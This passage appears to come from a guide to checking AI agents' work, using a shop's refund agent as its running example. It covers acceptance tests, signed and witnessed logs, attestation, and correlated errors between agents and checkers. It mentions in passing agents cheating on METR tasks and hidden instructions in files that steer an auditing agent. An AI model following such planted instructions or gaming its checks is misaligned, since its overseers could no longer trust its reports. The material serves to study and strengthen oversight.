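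Even when the tests are sound, someone has to decide how to count awkward cases, and that decision can affect the result more than anything else. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

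The shop's compliance figure can vary by a similar amount without any cheating. Suppose 40 refunds in a month exceed $500. A person approved 20 of them before payment and 15 after payment, and the approval records for the other 5 are missing. Compliance is 50% if only prior approval counts. Leaving out the missing records raises it to 57%, and accepting late approvals instead raises it to 88%. If the shop does both, compliance is 100%. Whoever writes the monthly report can choose among these figures unless the acceptance test already specifies the counting rule.

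### Trying the test on known results

An acceptance test is bad if it passes an empty or deliberately broken result, or if it fails one known to be good. All three cases are easy to try before the agent starts.

An empty result is the easiest one to try the test on. ddkang reports in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* that tau-bench scored an agent that did nothing as correct on 38% of airline tasks, probably because the right response to many of those requests is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten benchmarks and found that in seven of them the scoring did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. The shop can run its test on an order that nobody has touched, and the single-payment line should fail.

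The shop can make the broken results by copying the records of a good refund and introducing one fault into each copy: a payment of $6.86, a second payment, an approval dated after the payment, or a change to somebody else's order. Each copy should fail on the line written for its fault. The known good results should include refunds that an experienced clerk handled in an unusual but legitimate way, such as one where the payment went through on the second attempt.

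Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *AgentProofBench* that such trials predict how a test will perform in use. They had models write programs to check office tasks in four web services, then tried the programs on correct results, legitimate alternatives and deliberate faults. They then let 44 of the programs decide when an agent's work was ready to deliver, starting from two points in the same job. Of the 33 programs that had made no errors in the trials, 32 led to correct delivery from both points, compared with only one of the 11 that had made errors.

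That is a large difference, though the sample is small and the programs were not assigned their errors at random. However, the agents delivered the most correct work when nobody checked it and they received two neutral messages telling them to finish the request. When a checking program rejected an agent's work, the agent was told only that the work was not accepted. Naming the failed requirement might have helped more, but Ning and colleagues didn't test that.

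Some of the programs failed because they contained a hard-coded answer. One task required the agent to leave an item's status unchanged. A model had written the program for a case where the status was "Active", so the program always checked for "Active" and rejected correct work on an item marked "Dormant". A refund test with $686 typed into it would have the same fault, so the test has to calculate the amount due from each order.

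Another program judged all 12 of its main trial results correctly, then accepted work that left out a required file, a gap none of the 12 had exposed. The shop's list of faults will have gaps too, so whenever a bad refund gets past the test, somebody should add a copy of it to the broken results.

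## Grading the records a check relies on

An acceptance test can pass a bad refund if somebody has changed the records it reads. Suppose a manager at the shop forgets to approve the $686 refund before the agent sends it at 10:00 on 2 March. She notices the next day and adds an approval to the log, backdated to 09:40 on 2 March. The test's approval line now passes, and a checker can't tell that the entry was added a day after its timestamp.

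Ghanem and Al-Bander give each record an evidence grade from 0 to 3, based on who could have altered or invented it without detection. That could be the agent itself, the organisation that operates it (here, the shop), or the provider (the company that runs the agent's software and keeps its logs).

| Grade | Kind of record | Tampering it exposes | Tampering that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
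| 0 | The agent's own account | None | The agent can write anything |
| 1 | A log that the provider controls | Changes by the agent | The operator or the provider can rewrite entries |
| 2 | Signed records in a log that an outsider has witnessed | Changes by anyone after the record enters the log | The provider can invent a record before it enters the log |
| 3 | Records produced under attestation | Invention by the provider as well | Anyone who has broken the secure hardware can forge records |

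The agent's message about the $686 is grade 0 and its tool log is grade 1. The payments ledger fits the scheme less well. It is an unsigned log, which suggests grade 1, but it belongs to the payment company, so neither the shop nor the agent's provider can rewrite it. A checker who reads it directly can reasonably trust it more than the grade implies. If she uses a copy the shop downloaded last week, she also has to trust everyone who could have edited the file.

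A better auditor can't make up for an editable log. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a case in which an agent checks a company's invoices and logs the problems it finds, and an employee later rewrites the log. If the log is only grade 1, even an auditor appointed by a regulator has no evidence that would reveal the change.

### Signing one refund record

Grade 2 relies on several mechanisms, which are easiest to follow with a single record. Suppose the shop's gateway, the program that passes the agent's requests to the payment company, writes this line:

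> Order 5512; refund 68600 cents; sent 2 March, 10:00; reply: pending

The gateway first runs the line through a hash function, which turns any text into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same digest.

The gateway then signs the digest with a private key, a secret number that only the gateway should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to this exact text. If an administrator without the private key changes 68600 to 6860, the check fails.

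A signature shows which key signed the record, so its value as evidence depends on how well that key is protected. An administrator who can copy the key can change the amount in the record and sign it again. Signatures on individual records also don't reveal that a record was deleted, because the signatures on the remaining records are still valid.

### Linking the records together

Linking the records makes deletions visible. The simplest way is a hash chain, in which the gateway computes each digest from the new record and the previous digest. Changing or deleting the $686 record then changes every digest after it.

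Checking one record in a long chain requires recomputing many digests, so large logs often use a Merkle tree instead. Suppose the log has four records on 2 March, with digests h1 to h4, and the $686 refund is the third. The gateway hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34. It then hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root, a single digest for the whole log.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. The shop gives the checker the $686 record and two digests, h4 and h12. She hashes the record herself to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines that with h12. If the result matches the root, the record is the one that went into the log, because changing the amount would have produced a different root. For a log of 10,000 records she needs at most 14 digests, and she doesn't have to see any other customer's refund.

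A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose four more records arrive on 3 March, so a new root covers all eight. The shop supplies the combined digest of records 5 to 8, and the checker hashes it together with the old root. If the result matches the new root, the first four records are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

### A witness outside the shop

Both proofs depend on a root that the shop can't replace. If the shop keeps the only copy, an administrator with the signing key can change the amount, rebuild the tree and present the new root, and the checker won't detect the change. The shop therefore has to send each root to an outside witness, such as an accounting firm, which keeps a dated copy.

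Web archives have a similar weakness. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (Aturban, Alam and colleagues, 2019) points out that some archives give users no data for checking whether a saved page has changed. When such data exist, they come from the same archive as the page.

A witness also helps with the manager's late approval. She typed the time 09:40 herself, but the witness's copies show when the log first contained the entry. If the approval first appears under a root from 3 March, the shop can't show that it came before the payment. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), an individual proposal to the internet standards body IETF, raises the same problem for AI laboratories. A laboratory could register its model after the safety evaluation became public and backdate the claim.

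The dates are only as precise as the interval between roots. If the shop sends a root every 15 minutes, the witness may not yet have a root covering a genuine approval from 09:58 when the money leaves at 10:00. The gateway would have to hold large refunds until the next root, which seems a minor delay for payments that already wait for a manager.

### Proving which program wrote the record

Grade 2 doesn't protect against a record that was false from the start. The provider could change the gateway to write an approval nobody gave, sign it and log it before the payment, and the record would pass every check described so far.

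Attestation provides hardware-backed proof of which code and configuration produced a record. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or change it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how a secure chip hashes the firmware and software that the enclave loads when it starts. The program then generates a new pair of keys, and the chip signs a statement containing the hashes and the new public key, using its own signing key, which can't be extracted.

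An outsider compares the hashes in the statement with those of the published, approved version. If they match, any record signed with the new key came from that version. If the provider had altered the gateway, the hashes would differ.

Someone who tampers with the $686 record therefore has to get past each of these checks:

| What the person does | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| Changes the amount without the signing key | Signature |
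| Changes the amount and signs again | Inclusion proof against the witnessed root |
| Changes or deletes the record and rebuilds the whole tree | Consistency proof between the witnessed root and the new one |
| Alters the gateway so that it writes a false record | Attestation |
| Breaks the secure hardware and forges the attestation | None |

Most organisations probably don't need the attestation row. Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled four kinds of fault mathematically and found that grade 3 evidence did no better than grade 2. Grade 3 helped only when they added a fifth kind, in which the provider invents records before logging them. An organisation that isn't worried about its provider can reasonably stop at grade 2.

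### What attested checks have cost so far

Schnabl and colleagues designed *Attestable Audits* to let a company prove its model's score on a safety test without showing the auditor the model or seeing the test. The company uploads the encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with an attestation. Users can later check that they are talking to the model that was tested.

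The researchers ran the prototype on Amazon's enclaves with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclaves had no graphics processor (GPU) and little memory, so they used a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| | Enclave, compressed model | Ordinary GPU, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
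| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest came from working without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times with a GPU that supports enclaves, but they didn't measure this.

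If the refund agent writes 1,000 tokens per refund, a month's work would cost $580 in this enclave and $12 on the GPU. A shop could afford that, but speed is a bigger problem, because one enclave would need about 63 days to write that text. A compressed small model is also a poor choice for handling other people's money.

The shop could avoid both problems by putting only the gateway in an enclave, since the gateway is a short program with no language model in it. The shop would still have to trust the hardware's maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same job on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. However, a single broken enclave could then leak the confidential data.

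*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) also keeps the language model outside the enclave. Its system lets an outsider ask questions about private files without seeing them. An auditing agent reads the files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Before the agent starts, the owner hands over a list of file digests and so can't swap a file halfway through. The owner and the agent both sign a hash chain of every request and reply.

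Restricting the answers also limits what the outsider can learn. An answer with four possible values carries at most 2 bits of information, so 40 questions per session reveal at most 80 bits, far less than a 256-bit encryption key.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. When Rowstron paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the system correctly answered "no" every time when asked whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. In an earlier trial on Rowstron's own project, the system detected that the code didn't yet implement the limits on questions described in the draft paper.

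The test computer didn't support enclaves, so Rowstron simulated both the enclave and the attestation. The model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran remotely, so Google's service received some of the files' contents. The study is therefore better evidence that an agent can answer such questions than that the hardware would protect the files.

### A sound record of part of the data

None of these mechanisms shows how much a record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this gap using data from Certisyn, a verification infrastructure provider that applied their grades to its own records. Certisyn had read 3,413 public web addresses a total of 4,734 times and stored a digest of what it received.

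The study's software stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes. Seventy-four addresses returned exactly that many, and another eight sent compressed data that was cut off at the limit and expanded past it when unpacked. The study excluded all 82 because the readings may have been partial. The digest of a cut-off page is correct for the bytes that were read, but it would be evidence about only the first part of the page even if Certisyn had signed it, produced it under attestation and had it witnessed.

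Certisyn also found 298 pages whose digest changed between readings. The byte count stayed the same in 294 of them, so a check that compared only length would have missed nearly every change.

These figures come from a company with a commercial interest in verification. Their author, Joel Hillier, has also disclosed to the IETF a patent filing related to his proposals there. A changed digest doesn't mean that anything important on the page has changed, because the difference could be a date or a random code of fixed length. Aturban, Klein and Van de Sompel, in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, reject hashes altogether for checking archived pages. The 294 cases are a good reason not to rely on length, but they don't show how often a meaningful change leaves the length the same. The point about truncated pages is more certain, because any tool with a reading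 limit can have this problem.

Ghanem and Al-Bander require every record a conclusion depends on to have a declared scope: whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it excludes and why. A record without a declared scope can support conclusions only about what was observed, whatever its grade. They keep scope separate from grade because a complete record can be tampered with and a partial one can be attested.

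The shop could easily run into the same problem. Suppose the clerk's program starts downloading the 10,000 refunds for March, but the download stops at row 5,000. Every refund above $500 in those rows has an approval, so the program reports no violations and signs the result. A declared scope would show that 5,000 refunds are missing because of a row limit, so the clerk would know she had checked only half of March's refunds.

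### Refunds without a record

A log can also be incomplete because the software never wrote an entry. Certainly (2026), a company that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity, reported that 5,868 certificates lacked some or all of their expected audit log entries. It had issued them at 280 to 360 per second in a load test, and the operating system's logging channel couldn't keep up. All but one were test certificates. Certainly found the gap during its annual audit. This is the company's own preliminary account, but it had little reason to invent the problem.

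Better cryptography would not have revealed those gaps. *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026), a proposal for an internet standard, explains that a hash chain can reveal that someone removed or reordered records, but not that an event was never recorded. Comparing the log with a count from the system that did the work can reveal missing records. If the payment company counts 10,000 refunds and the gateway has 9,997 records, three refunds either bypassed the gateway or had their records lost.

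The comparison has to allow for differences between clocks. Doğru describes a case in which a three-second difference could make a recorded event look unrecorded. The comparison also proves much less if one organisation runs both systems, because that organisation could suppress both the count and the record. The shop's comparison is stronger because its payment company keeps the other count.

### Genuine records that mislead

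Attestation shows which program ran, but that program may have a fault. For example, the attestation for the approval rule that mistakes dollars for cents still matches the approved version, because the rule's own code hasn't changed. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a safeguard package that loaded without most of its rules. Attesting the package alone would not have revealed this, so the attestation also has to cover the configuration in use.

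Rowstron's auditing agent could also produce a wrong result with valid signatures. The owner of the files can hide an instruction in them, such as to ignore errors, and the agent may follow it. The hash chain preserves that instruction as evidence, but this helps only if someone suspects a problem and checks.

The agent's judgements were also somewhat unstable. Three of the five questions concerned only the code, such as whether it seemed complete, but 18 of the 63 answers to them changed when Rowstron supplied the wrong paper. (Rowstron says fewer than 20% of the answers changed, which seems to count all 105 answers.) An attestation would have given the same assurance for the answers before and after the change.

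A genuine log may also leave out who approved a refund. Some agent software approves routine requests automatically, so an entry marked only "approved" could mean that a manager made the decision or that a rule approved the refund without one. The gateway has to record which of these happened.

Finally, the outside system that a checker queries may return false information, and the log will record it unchanged. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) altered some of the responses that security-testing agents received and found that more checking didn't always recover the truth.

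### Choosing which records to protect

Signing, linking and witnessing everything the refund agent does would create a privacy problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that higher grades mean keeping more records in a more durable form, and records of an agent's tool calls may contain personal data. They recommend protecting only the records that a conclusion depends on. This also reduces the work of verification, which grows in proportion to the number of protected records.

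For the approval rule, the shop needs to protect the list of refunds, the approvals for the large ones, and the payment company's count. In a month with 40 refunds above $500, it would have 40 approvals to protect. The customers' messages can stay in an ordinary system where the shop can delete them once it no longer needs them.

The witness receives only roots, so it doesn't learn who the customers are. A checker who receives individual digests might be able to guess the records behind them, because an order number and an amount have few likely values. The gateway can prevent this by adding a long random string to each record before hashing it.

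Records that must last many years need further care because the cryptography protecting them may weaken. *Technology Innovation Institute* (Aaraj, 2026), a commentary by that institute's chief executive, recommends building systems so that their cryptography can be replaced. Being able to replace it matters more for a bank or a hospital than for a shop whose refund disputes mostly end within months.

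Unless the law requires more, the shop could reasonably aim for grade 2 on its approvals and read the payment company's ledger directly for everything else. Attesting the gateway would be worth the trouble if the provider could gain from a false approval, for example because it had promised to compensate the shop for every unapproved refund.

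## Choosing a checker that does not share the agent's mistakes

Reliable records don't help if the checker misreads them the way the agent did. A shared-cause miss is an error that both miss for the same reason, such as relying on the same model or data feed. It is hard to notice because it looks like a confirmation, as when the agent and the checker both report that an incorrect refund is fine.

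### How often both miss the same problem

Suppose the shop prepares 1,000 test refunds, each with a planted problem, such as a closed account or an already refunded order. The agent misses the problem in 100 of them. A checker that works through the same 1,000 separately also misses 100. Both have a miss rate of 10%, but the checker's usefulness to the shop depends on how much the two sets of 100 overlap.

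Suppose an agent misses 100 problems and its checker misses 10% of problems overall. About 10 of the agent's 100 will get past both if their misses are independent, but all 100 will if the checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the agent.

Most cases fall in between, and a formula covers them. Let A be 1 when the agent overlooks a problem and 0 when it doesn't, and let B be the same for the checker. The average of A is the agent's miss rate, pA, and its variance is pA(1 − pA). The covariance of A and B is the amount by which the chance of a joint miss exceeds pA·pB, the chance under independence. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances gives the correlation, ρ. Rearranged, this is the formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander use:

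> Chance that both miss = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

With both miss rates at 10%, the square root is 0.09, so the chance is 1% plus 9% times ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Problems that get past both, of 1,000 | Share of the agent's misses that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 90% |
| 0.4375 | 4.94% | 49 | 51% |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 0% |

The checker catches 90% of the 1,000 problems in every row, so a good overall catch rate is a poor guide to how many of this agent's mistakes the checker will catch. The shop should recalculate the rate using only the problems its agent overlooked.

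### How many opinions a panel provides

A common response to an unreliable checker is to add more checkers and let them vote. Correlation limits this too.

The variance of one checker's misses is p(1 − p). For the average of n independent checkers it is p(1 − p)/n, which is why a larger panel gives a steadier answer. When the checkers' misses are correlated, each one also varies together with the other n − 1, and the variance of the average becomes p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Setting this equal to the variance for some smaller number of independent checkers gives the panel's effective number of opinions:

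> Effective opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of n checkers have an average correlation of ρ, the checkers are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Survey researchers developed this formula because ten people from one household give a pollster less information than ten strangers do. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5, any number of checkers is worth no more than two independent ones.

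In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

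The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. When Kohli simulated nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns, their majority vote was right on about 94%.

The models agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of those, or 9%. If models this accurate made their mistakes independently, a unanimous mistake would be extremely rare.

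Ambiguity in the sentence pairs is probably not the main reason the models' errors overlap, although some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. Even on the pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel provided only 2.7 effective opinions. In a different task, choosing the better of two answers, it provided 2.0. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

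Models from different companies were only slightly less correlated than models from the same company, at 0.39 compared with about 0.44. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that another panel did somewhat better, with ten openly available judges worth 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

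A better way of combining the votes might recover some of the loss. Kohli tried established methods that weight the models by their estimated reliability, and the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. However, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that, under some conditions, a rule that models how judges err together keeps improving as judges are added, while a rule that assumes independence doesn't. To use such a rule, the shop would need cases with known answers to learn how its judges' errors are related.

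Ghanem and Al-Bander round Kohli's result to two opinions, which gives the 0.4375 in the table. Using the measured average of 0.391 would lower the joint misses from 4.94% to 4.5%. They describe Kohli's result as only indicative for auditing an agent's work, because Kohli's models were judging text.

### Programs written apart that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method should be highly reliable if the teams make different mistakes.

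In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide whether radar readings justified launching an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work. Every program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

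Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Studying at different universities didn't prevent shared mistakes, since every common fault in the researchers' preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

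Knight and Leveson tested only one small program and kept their conclusion narrow: N-version programming might still work, although less well than it would if the versions failed independently. Some supporters of the technique criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

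Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million further cases, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake, which appeared across different models and languages, was to use the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

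Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest failed 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419, because at least two of their members usually shared the same mistake, which voting could not remove.

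### Hard cases produce shared errors too

Programs can fail on the same inputs even if they share no components. Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 that this can happen because some inputs are harder than others, and programs all tend to fail on the hard ones.

Suppose 800 of the shop's 1,000 planted problems are so obvious that every reviewer catches them, and the other 200 are subtle enough that each reviewer has a 50% chance of missing each one. Every reviewer then has a miss rate of 10%. Two reviewers have a 25% chance of both missing a subtle problem, so 50 problems get past both, five times the 10 expected if their misses were independent. The correlation is 0.44, about the level that Ghanem and Al-Bander took from Kohli, even though these reviewers share nothing except the problems they review.

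In general, the chance that both the agent and the checker miss an error is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance in difficulty across cases. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs developed by different methods, and argued that using different methods may improve reliability. If the cases that are hard for the agent are easy for the checker, the rate of joint misses can fall below the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

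It helps if the checker works differently from the agent, as well as coming from a different supplier. A confident customer message may mislead a language model, but it has no effect on a program that only adds up ledger entries.

### Common causes and four grades of sharing

Reliability engineers measure common-cause failures with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable its backup. If two pumps run on the same power supply and power cuts cause 5% of each pump's failures, the beta factor is 0.05.

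Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same model to an agent and its checker. With probability γ, a shared component makes both miss a problem. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability q. Each therefore misses the problem with probability γ + (1 − γ)q, and both miss it with probability γ + (1 − γ)q².

Fitting this to miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.4375 gives a γ of about 4.6%. In the shop's 1,000 test refunds, the agent and the checker would both miss 46 problems for a shared reason and about three by coincidence. The beta factor is 46 out of the agent's 100 misses, or 0.46. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives an expected range of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of deliberately different design.

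Because the shop can't easily measure γ, Ghanem and Al-Bander grade a checker by listing what it shares with the agent:

| Grade | What the checker shares with the agent | Assumed beta factor | Share of the agent's misses caught, in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same model and version, instructions, guardrails, tools and hosting | 0.90 | 10% |
| 1 | Different version of the model, but common tools, guardrails or hosting | 0.70 | 29% |
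| 2 | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a common cloud service | 0.46 | 51% |
| 3 | No learned component in common, and a separate route to the data | 0.05 | 86% |

A checker normally gets grade 3 by combining models from several vendors with a deterministic program, which always gives the same result for the same input. A deterministic program alone can also qualify if it gets its data by a separate route. If a vendor won't disclose which model its checker runs on, the checker gets grade 1 at most. This seems right, because two products with different names may well use the same model.

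The order of the grades is more trustworthy than the numbers. Only the beta factor for grade 2 is based on Kohli's measurement of AI models; the others are not based on any such measurement. Ghanem and Al-Bander also warn against quoting the catch rates as predictions for a real system.

Some evidence suggests that grade 0 is as poor as they assume. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports a related experiment in which two copies of one model worked in sequence. Of the tasks that at least one copy failed, both failed 90%. Changing the model weakened this association, but changing only the vendor did not. The second copy received the first one's work, so some of its failures may have come from that work rather than from a shared blind spot.

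### One different checker or many similar ones

In the common-cause model, adding more checkers of the same kind reduces the coincidental misses, but every checker still misses the γ share. Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that one sufficiently different checker can beat any number of similar ones. With the figures above, an agent and eight similar checkers would together miss 4.64% of the problems, while an agent and one fully independent checker would miss 1%.

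Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, objected that the 4.6% floor doesn't follow from the data. Kohli's correlation describes pairs of models, so it determines how often two reviewers miss the same problem but not how often a third would miss it too. The pairs would show the same correlation if there were no floor and some problems were harder than others, as with the 200 subtle refunds.

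Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the objection and report a model of each kind, both fitted to the same pairwise figures:

| Reviewers, including the agent | All miss: common causes | All miss: varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

They now describe 4.6% as an upper limit on the floor, which could be as low as zero. They still expect a floor above zero wherever similar checkers all fail on the same problem, such as a malicious instruction that works on a whole family of models.

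They also accept that the 1% is an ideal. In their model, an agent and one grade 2 checker together miss 4.9% of problems, and a grade 3 checker reduces that to 1.4%.

Toeda's objection means that a second or third similar checker might be worth having if nothing better is available. But it doesn't show that similar checkers are a good choice, since even in the right-hand column the shop needs eight of them to match one independent checker.

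The shop could find out which column is closer to its situation by running the agent and at least two similar checkers on its planted problems and counting how often all three miss. The columns give 47 and 32 such misses per 1,000 problems, so a test with 100 problems would hardly distinguish them. The method also fails for very rare errors. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failure for software that must almost never fail.

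### What each kind of checker may still share

The shop has four realistic choices, and none of them is completely separate from the agent.

| Checker | What it may still share with the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Newer version of the same model | Much of its training, the vendor's guardrails, the tools and the data feed |
| Another vendor's model | Similar training text, the data feed, and weakness on the same hard cases |
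| Deterministic program | The data feed, software libraries, and a misreading of the refund policy |
| Person | The agent's summary, an unclear policy, and weakness on the same hard cases |

A newer version of the same model is the easiest checker to install but probably the least useful. It may be more accurate overall, but the shop needs it to be accurate on the cases the old one gets wrong, and a general benchmark score doesn't measure that.

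Another vendor's model is a better checker, although Kohli's results suggest that the gain may be modest. It also doesn't help when both models get the same bad data. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents reported the fault in 91% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a wrong value that looked plausible. If the shop's connection to the payment company returns last week's status for a refund, a second model that uses the same connection gets the same outdated but plausible status.

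A deterministic program has no training in common with the agent. It can compare 10,000 refunds with the ledger in seconds, and persuasive language in a customer's message doesn't affect it. But it can still repeat the agent's mistakes if it shares the agent's code. *Never verify a result with the tool that produced it* (2026) describes a software module that garbled lists of tags. Logging the module's steps would only have shown in more detail how it produced the wrong lists. An unrelated program produced the correct lists from the same file, so the fault had to be in the module rather than the file. If that program had used the module's code to read the file, it would have garbled the lists too, and comparing the two outputs would have shown no difference. For the same reason, the shop's program should not reuse the agent's code for converting dollars to cents.

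A program can also inherit a mistake from its author. Suppose the policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but the employee who wrote the agent's instructions thought the 30 days began with the order. If she also writes the checker, both will wrongly refuse the same refunds, and the checker won't reveal the mistake. Separating the agent from the checking code doesn't establish that they fail on different cases when they have the same author, which *Bounded Loops* lists as an open problem.

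Ghanem and Al-Bander treat a person who redoes a check from the original records as grade 3 for that check because she shares no software with the agent, though they note that she may still struggle with the same hard cases. A clerk who reads only the agent's summary is a much weaker check. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective opinions on the sentence tasks, roughly twice as many as the nine models.

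The best check on the refund agent is probably a combination of a short program, another vendor's model and a clerk. The program can use its own connection to the payment company to compare every refund with the company's ledger. It can't tell whether a customer wanted a refund or a replacement, so the model could read the messages and send doubtful cases to the clerk. Someone who didn't write the program should compare its rules with the refund policy.

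### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics provides the clearest example of what a deterministic checker can do. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program tests whether each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Anyone can rerun the check on their own computer, and the result does not depend on whether the author was an expert, a student or an unreliable AI model.

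This matters more now that models can write proofs faster than people can read them. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A mathematician checking those results has to follow the whole argument, but when there is a Lean proof, Lean checks the steps and she can concentrate on whether the formal statement and its definitions mean what the manuscript claims.

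Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended, only whether the proof establishes that statement. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who overlooks this can prove a different statement from the one they had in mind. A statement can also be true because it applies to nothing. "Every refund above $500 has an approval" is true in a month with no refunds above $500.

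Suppose a programmer proves that the code for the shop's gateway never sends an unapproved refund above 50,000. If the proof is valid and the gateway runs exactly that code, the limit holds for every amount the gateway receives, and no testing is needed to confirm it. But the proof doesn't show that those amounts are in cents. It also doesn't rule out the agent sending a $343 refund twice, because it covers only single refunds.

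Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof, because the statement may be only one line long, while the gateway's code may run to hundreds. The shop could show the statement to a manager who knows the refund policy but did not help write that line, and ask her what it would allow.

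## Using a model as the checker

Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but no comparable program can tell whether a customer's message asks for a refund or a replacement. A shop that receives 10,000 messages a month will probably use a model, because reading them all is too much work for most shops' staff. How far the shop can trust the model's verdict depends largely on what the model has access to and what it can do.

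| Set-up | What it does with the $686 refund | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check | The refund agent looks up its own payment before reporting | It may repeat its original misunderstanding |
| Transcript reader | Another model reads the agent's messages and tool log | It sees only what the agent's software recorded |
| Inspecting judge | Another model queries the ledger and the approval log | It may misjudge good evidence |
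| Check writer | A model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it on every refund | The program may test the wrong thing |

A model that checks a result by reading the transcript has the least evidence, and Advani's best transcript reader scored only 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5. If a model writes a checking program instead, the team can test that program on known results before relying on it.

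### When an agent checks its own work

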